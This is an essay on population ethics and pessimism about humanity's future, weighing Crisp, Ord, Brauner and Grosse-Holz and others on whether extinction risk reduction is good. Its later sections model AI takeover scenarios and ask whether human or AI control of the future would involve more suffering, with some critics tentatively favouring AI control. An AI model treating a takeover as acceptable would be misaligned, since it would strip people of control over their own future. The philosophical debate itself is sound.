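People often defend a threshold with stories. In Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a joyful city depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, whom the city uses for its own benefit. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives far away and the city's joy does not depend on her pain, but rescuing her would destroy that joy.

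Roger Crisp's cases do not depend on anyone using the victim. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who thought that judging an outcome means imagining going through the experiences in it. Crisp imagines God offering him the chance to live through every pain and pleasure that will ever occur if life continues, and says he would not jump at the opportunity.

The test stops people from treating agony as something that happens only to others. But nobody can imagine so many experiences, and Ord's essay gives good reasons to distrust intuitions about millions and billions. Crisp's paper *Pessimism about the Future* therefore uses a single hour of torture by electric shock. Crisp finds the view that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour as reasonable as the view that some amount could.

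Crisp adds that most people who judge the question have never been tortured, and that survivors say they cannot convey what it was like. People may also forget how bad their pain was. The writer Harriet Martineau found that she could not recall her own excruciating pains once they had passed. But future joy is also hard to judge, because nobody has yet felt joy as great as Ord hopes for. Crisp answers that the future may also bring unimaginable horrors, and that these two possibilities cancel out.

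Crisp faces a harder problem if the hour of torture is split into 3,600 seconds scattered across an immensely long and happy life. Refusing such a life looks like a mistake, even though the seconds add up to the same hour. Crisp replies that people may be underestimating the total, and that much of torture's horror lies in dread and despair that build up over time. The point about dread is more convincing, but it means that the scattered seconds are not equivalent to the hour.

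Crisp argues only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, not that it is true. He says he is "not claiming that extinction would be good", only that it might be, and that the possibility therefore deserves more study. On this view, Ord can still be an optimist, but he can't treat optimism as the obvious default.

### When the size of the good future stops mattering

The earlier example gave survival a 60 per cent chance of a good future and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one. If the terrible future is worth −100 and the good one is worth G, the expected value of survival is 0.6G − 10. An optimist can always make this positive by showing that the good future is large enough. With a lexical threshold, the amount of suffering beyond the threshold matters first. Suppose the terrible future contains some of this suffering and extinction involves none.

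| Value of the good future (G) | Expected value with ordinary addition | Verdict with a lexical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | Extinction is better |
| 100 | +50 | Extinction is better |
| 1,000,000 | +599,990 | Extinction is better |

Cutting the chance of the terrible future to 1 per cent would not change the last column either. Crisp thinks such judgements have the advantage of avoiding many practical questions about probabilities. But this is also a serious weakness, because if any chance of such suffering outweighs any benefit, then nobody should have a child, however happy that child is likely to be. Mogensen cites Michael Huemer's related objection that lexical theories give absurd results when outcomes are uncertain. A supporter could ignore very small chances, but a 10 per cent chance would still count.

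### Creating happy lives

Other critics accept that happiness can outweigh suffering within a life, but deny that creating extra happy people makes the world better. In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, Ord compares the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, with views based on average well-being and with person-affecting views, on which adding happy lives is neutral. He argues that person-affecting views often have counterintuitive results, particularly about avoiding lives with negative well-being.

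Some philosophers repair this with what Ord calls an asymmetry principle: new happy lives do not make an outcome better, but new miserable lives make it worse. Suppose a future contains happy lives worth +100 in total and miserable lives worth −20. If "neutral" means that the happy lives count for exactly zero, the future is worth −20. Mogensen denies that the asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. One way to resist that inference is to hold that a world with extra happy lives is neither better nor worse than one without them, nor exactly as good, so the mixed future may not be worse than extinction. But this would not support Ord's conclusion that extinction is a terrible loss. He needs something closer to Chappell's view in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that it is good in itself for "awesome" lives to come into existence.

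As a fallback, Ord writes that "all but the most implausible" of these views still attach immense importance to preventing a permanent collapse of civilisation, and that most threats of extinction also threaten collapse. Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, shares Ord's priorities but thinks this claim is overstated. If lost happy lives don't count, far less is at stake. People in a collapsed civilisation might still have lives worth living, in which case the asymmetry gives no reason to prevent their existence. A collapse might also soon end in recovery or extinction.

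In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord examine how people unsure which view is right could choose by maximising expected moral value. This means weighting an option's value under each theory by how likely that theory is to be true. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the options that are best on the Total View, even for someone who thinks that view unlikely. The same holds for Critical Level views, on which a new life counts as good only above a certain level of well-being. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to the Total View, on which protecting humanity has a value of N, and a 90 per cent chance to a view that is indifferent to extinction and counts the sacrifices needed to prevent it as a loss of 5. Protecting humanity then has an expected moral value of 0.1N − 4.5, which is positive when N exceeds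 45.

Ord concludes in the appendix that preventing extinction is imperative even when we take account of theories that are indifferent to it. The calculation supports him, but a suffering-focused theory can count survival as bad. If 10 of the 90 percentage points go to a theory on which survival is worth −2N, the total becomes 0.1N − 0.2N − 4, or −0.1N − 4, so a bigger future makes the result worse. A lexical threshold is even harder for this method to handle, since anyone who gives it some credence must either let it override every other theory or find a way to limit its influence.

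## If bad futures are possible, is reducing AI risk still worthwhile?

Ord wants to prevent some of the futures that pessimists fear. In *The Precipice*, he counts both extinction and a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as existential catastrophes.

A bad future counts as an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense only if it is permanent. A civilisation that treats its animals or its poor worse every century, but could still change course, keeps its potential. This decline might cause enormous suffering, but it would become an existential catastrophe only once the civilisation could no longer reverse it.

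Counting dystopia as an existential risk helps Ord's argument less than it seems to. In the earlier example, a 60 per cent chance of +10 and a 10 per cent chance of −100 gave survival an expected value of −4. If people halved the chance of the terrible future, and a future worth 0 took the other 5 per cent, survival would be worth 6 − 5 = +1, and saving humanity from extinction would become worthwhile. But that improvement would come entirely from the work against tyranny. Someone who only stopped a deadly pandemic would make survival more likely while its expected value was still −4.

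### Keeping the choice open

Ord wants humanity to proceed in three phases, according to a passage from his book quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, a period for working out what kind of future to aim for. Only then would humanity set about achieving its potential. Existential security requires very low risk because even small risks add up. At 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 centuries is about 0.005 per cent. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that humanity was still mainly dealing with urgent threats, and that the norms and treaties needed for lasting safety would take decades.

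This plan suggests an answer to the pessimist. If humanity survives and finds that its future would be bad, it can still change course or stop, whereas extinction can't be undone even if the future would have been good. Ord makes this argument briefly when he urges readers who expect a bad future to protect humanity until people know more. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a master's thesis, credits the fuller argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to MacAskill, who wrote in 2014 that a surviving humanity could always let itself die out later.

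Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so its expected value is zero. If people could always recognise the bad future and stop it, waiting to see which future was coming would bring a large gain, raising the expected value of survival to (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5.

One objection in the thesis extract is that people would need both the ability and the wish to change course. A civilisation wise enough to give up its future for moral reasons, and coordinated enough to do it, would rarely have produced a terrible future. The futures most in need of correction are those run by people who don't care or can't cooperate. If people would stop only one in twenty of the bad futures, survival would be worth 5 − 4.75 = 0.25 instead of 5.

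Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, although they argue that preventing extinction is good. In their model, the value of the future has a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option to refrain from settling space adds only 0.07. A single group could defeat everyone else's decision to stay on Earth by settling space alone. This much option value might persuade someone who can't tell whether the future will be good or bad, but it won't persuade a confident pessimist.

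Extinction can't be reversed, but settling distant planets or handing control to a powerful AI would also be hard to reverse. If people build such an AI before they have decided what they want from it, the long reflection may come too late. Ord's recent proposals address this problem. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview recorded in July 2026 in which Ord called for a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas someone has to make a compelling case for lifting a moratorium. He added that if less than half of humanity wanted superintelligence, building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify.

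### What future agents will want

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that welfare adds up across individuals. On that assumption, nearly everything at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings. They first project today's world onto other planets and get no clear answer. Their model gives a positive result if a creature's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative one if it is weighted by the square root of that number. With the square root, a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth, which is enough for suffering wild animals to outweigh happy people.

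They therefore rely more on what future agents will want for others. These agents will probably have more time, knowledge and intelligence for moral thinking than people today, so their values may come to resemble those we would reach after long reflection. If they don't reflect, they could end up with almost any values, but very few of those are the exact opposite of what we would want. So agents with powerful technology should deliberately create what we value far more often than what we would hate.

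The argument is weakest on unintended harm. Suppose 30 per cent of future resources go to aims we would share, 1 per cent to opposite aims and 69 per cent to unrelated ones. If each unit spent on shared aims is worth +1 and each unit spent on opposite aims is worth −1, these total +29 per 100 units of resources. The unrelated spending would outweigh that if it did accidental harm of more than about 0.42 per unit. Brauner and Grosse-Holz recognise this danger, citing factory farming. They expect deliberate efforts to matter more, since minds designed for bliss would contain far more welfare per unit of resources than minds designed for work.

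They add three further reasons for preventing extinction:

- Humanity's descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe.
- If humans died out, another species might settle space and do it worse.
- Work against pandemics or nuclear war also prevents lesser disasters and encourages cooperation. By their rough estimate, preventing lesser disasters has about half the long-term impact of preventing extinction.

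They conclude that preventing extinction from causes other than AI is good in expectation on many moral views. But they concede that work aimed narrowly at preventing extinction looks neutral or unexciting on the least favourable view, which gives strong priority to reducing suffering.

### Where critics disagree

Critics object to simply adding up welfare because it leads to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion: a world with vast numbers of people in torment can be better than one where everyone thrives, provided it also contains enough lives barely worth living. This is a serious problem, but milder suffering-focused views share it. If suffering counts ten times as heavily, the same result follows with ten times as many of those barely good lives.

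They also doubt that a future whose inhabitants share our values would necessarily be good. Evolution favours creatures that find life worth living despite its pain, and cultures that encourage large families outgrow those that don't. A civilisation that spreads through space will therefore probably approve of spreading, whether or not that is wise. Its values could be a refined version of our own and still give suffering too little weight, which should worry anyone who suspects that people already do this today.

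Another objection applies even to people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. Many people think a really good life needs several things together, such as freedom, friendship, knowledge and contact with reality. If there are five such conditions and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, all five are met only about a third of the time. Intense pain can make a life terrible without any such combination. On this view, agents with unrelated aims will produce something terrible by accident more easily than something wonderful. The objection is much weaker for hedonists, who think pleasure is good in the same simple way that pain is bad.

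Critics accept that other species might settle space, but ask how likely and how bad that would be. Suppose human settlement has a value of −5. If humans die out, another species settles space with probability *p*, and the result is *x* times as bad. Extinction then has an expected value of −5*px*, which is worse than −5 only if *px* is greater than 1. If *p* is 20 per cent, settlement by another species would have to be more than five times as bad as settlement by humans. A species that still had to evolve would also start millions of years later and reach less of the universe.

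People who could relieve suffering elsewhere also might not do so, and might spread wildlife instead. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with animals adds as much expected wildlife as Earth has now. If much of the benefit of preventing extinction comes from better cooperation, people could promote cooperation directly.

Together, these objections leave the case for preventing extinction far from robust, though it remains reasonable for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and expects future people to be moderately kind. The objections do not justify trying to cause extinction, which the same critics firmly reject because it would betray people with other values, discredit the effort to reduce suffering, and risk catastrophes that leave survivors worse off. These critics would rather improve the futures that may happen.

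### Ord's estimate of the risk from AI

In March 2020, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they did, he thought there was a 20 per cent chance that humanity would fail to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent risk, more than half of his one-in-six estimate of total existential risk.

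In his 2024 talk, he did not replace the figure. He said that none of his estimates had "moved that far" and that the changes in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have far more information about human values than the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book. The remaining difficulty is making them care about those values. He welcomed the new interest from governments but thought that the race between the world's largest companies had made things worse.

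By July 2026, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. His 80 per cent interval ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. If the remaining probability is split evenly between earlier and later dates, the chance of such AI arriving within a century is at most 90 per cent. Multiplying that by his 2020 estimate of a 20 per cent chance of losing control gives a risk of up to 18 per cent, though he may no longer hold that estimate.

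### Human control or AI control

Ord's 10 per cent is the chance that humanity loses control of its future in a bad way, but the universe wouldn't necessarily be empty afterwards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an AI with the wrong goals would probably settle space, and might create many digital minds to serve those goals. So the choice is often between two populated futures. If a future under human control is worth H and one under AI control is worth A, preventing a takeover gains H − A.

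| Value under human control (H) | Value under AI control (A) | Gain from preventing takeover |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 |
| +10 | −20 | +30 |
| −5 | −20 | +15 |
| −5 | 0 | −5 |

A pessimist who values a future under human control at −5 and one under AI control at −20 should work hard to prevent an AI takeover, even though both futures are bad. If the AI would leave nothing of value or disvalue behind, a future worth 0, the same pessimist has no reason to prevent a takeover. If the pessimist is unsure which AI future would follow and gives the −20 outcome a probability of *q*, preventing a takeover changes the expected value by −5 + 20*q*, which is positive when *q* is above 25 per cent.

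Pessimists may therefore treat AI differently from pandemics. If a pandemic wiped out humanity, some other species would have to evolve or arrive before anyone settled space, so *p* in the earlier formula might be small. An AI that took over would already be there to settle space, so *p* would be close to 1. Preventing the takeover would then be good even if the AI's future were only slightly worse than the human one. This is why Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that preventing extinction by misaligned AI is probably good even on the most sceptical view they consider.

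They also think that nearly all moral views would prefer a future guided by human values to one guided by an AI's arbitrary goals. That is plausible for anyone who values happiness, but much less certain for someone concerned mainly with suffering. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with feelings might have little reason to create minds that feel, whereas humans value conscious life and would probably create a lot of it, including some that is miserable. Some critics tentatively suspect that AI control would involve slightly less suffering. But humans have at least some wish to prevent pain, and there is too little evidence to be confident either way.

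A pessimist should ask who would be in control, as well as whether humans would be. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants would serve a tyrant as well as a democracy, so making AI obedient could help create the permanent dystopia that Ord wants to avoid.

Protecting people alive today gives everyone a separate reason to reduce AI risk. In the 2026 interview, Ord said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, without counting future generations.

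### Digital minds and the choice of AI work

Most of the beings in either future might be digital. Nobody knows whether software can have experiences, but if it can, people or AI systems could copy such minds in enormous numbers and use them as workers, subjects in simulated experiments or characters in entertainment. Evolution would not have shaped these minds, so the balance of pleasure and pain in animals is weak evidence about theirs. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little concern for these minds would greatly improve their lives, since designers who cared at all would prefer tools that enjoyed their work, but the record of factory farming is a reason to doubt this.

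Suffering among digital minds could become an s-risk, a risk of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. S-risks differ from existential risks, since an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without any suffering. A prosperous, free civilisation that relied on miserable digital minds would involve vast suffering, but it might keep its potential because it could still reform.

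These risks give pessimists a reason to prefer some kinds of AI safety work to others. Suppose both human and AI control carry a 10 per cent chance of digital suffering worth −200. Research that halved this chance would add 0.05 × 200 = 10 to the expected value of either future. The gain would be the same whether AI control was otherwise worth −20 or 0, the difference that decided whether preventing a takeover was good. Such research might include finding out which systems can suffer, setting rules for their treatment, or designing AI systems that don't threaten one another with cruelty. Optimists can support it too, because it would improve the future they hope to save.

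MacAskill's argument in *Better Futures* that survival is not enough also supports this kind of work. If extinction has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by the average value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the average value is 10 out of a possible 100, so the expected value is 8. Raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent increases the expected value to 9, while raising the average value to 20 increases it to 16. If the average value is instead −5, the expected value is −4. Raising the chance of survival to 90 per cent then lowers the expected value to −4.5, while raising the average value to +5 increases it to +4.

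Such calculations leave out how hard each improvement is to achieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing a particular disaster this century is easier than steering events for millions of years, since today's improvements in values or institutions may fade. Preventing a takeover has this advantage, and rules on digital minds would have it too if powerful AI systems were about to make them permanent.

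The far future is hard to forecast, which is a problem for both kinds of work. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) asks what follows if people have little or no idea whether the far future will be good. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, which shapes history. If people know nothing about the far future's value, its good and bad possibilities cancel out. Kruus finds that reducing existential risk is then less cost-effective than some global health charities.

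If we have even slight reason to think a good future is more likely than a bad one, or the reverse, the size of the future matters a great deal. Kruus quotes calculations by Greaves and MacAskill in which cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives if 10^14 people are still to come, and 10^16 lives if 10^24 are. If the probability of a good future exceeds that of an equally bad one by one in a million, the benefit shrinks to one life in the smaller case and ten billion in the larger. For anyone who thinks the bad future is more likely by the same margin, the result is a loss of the same size.

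It seems too strong to say that the choice about AI is made in total ignorance. Even if people cannot predict whether human civilisation will be good overall, they can have some reason to think it would treat sentient beings better than an AI system indifferent to them would. The value of preventing a takeover depends on that difference, not on the total value of the future. But the reasons for expecting humans to do better come from a short and mixed record, so they justify only a modest preference for human control.
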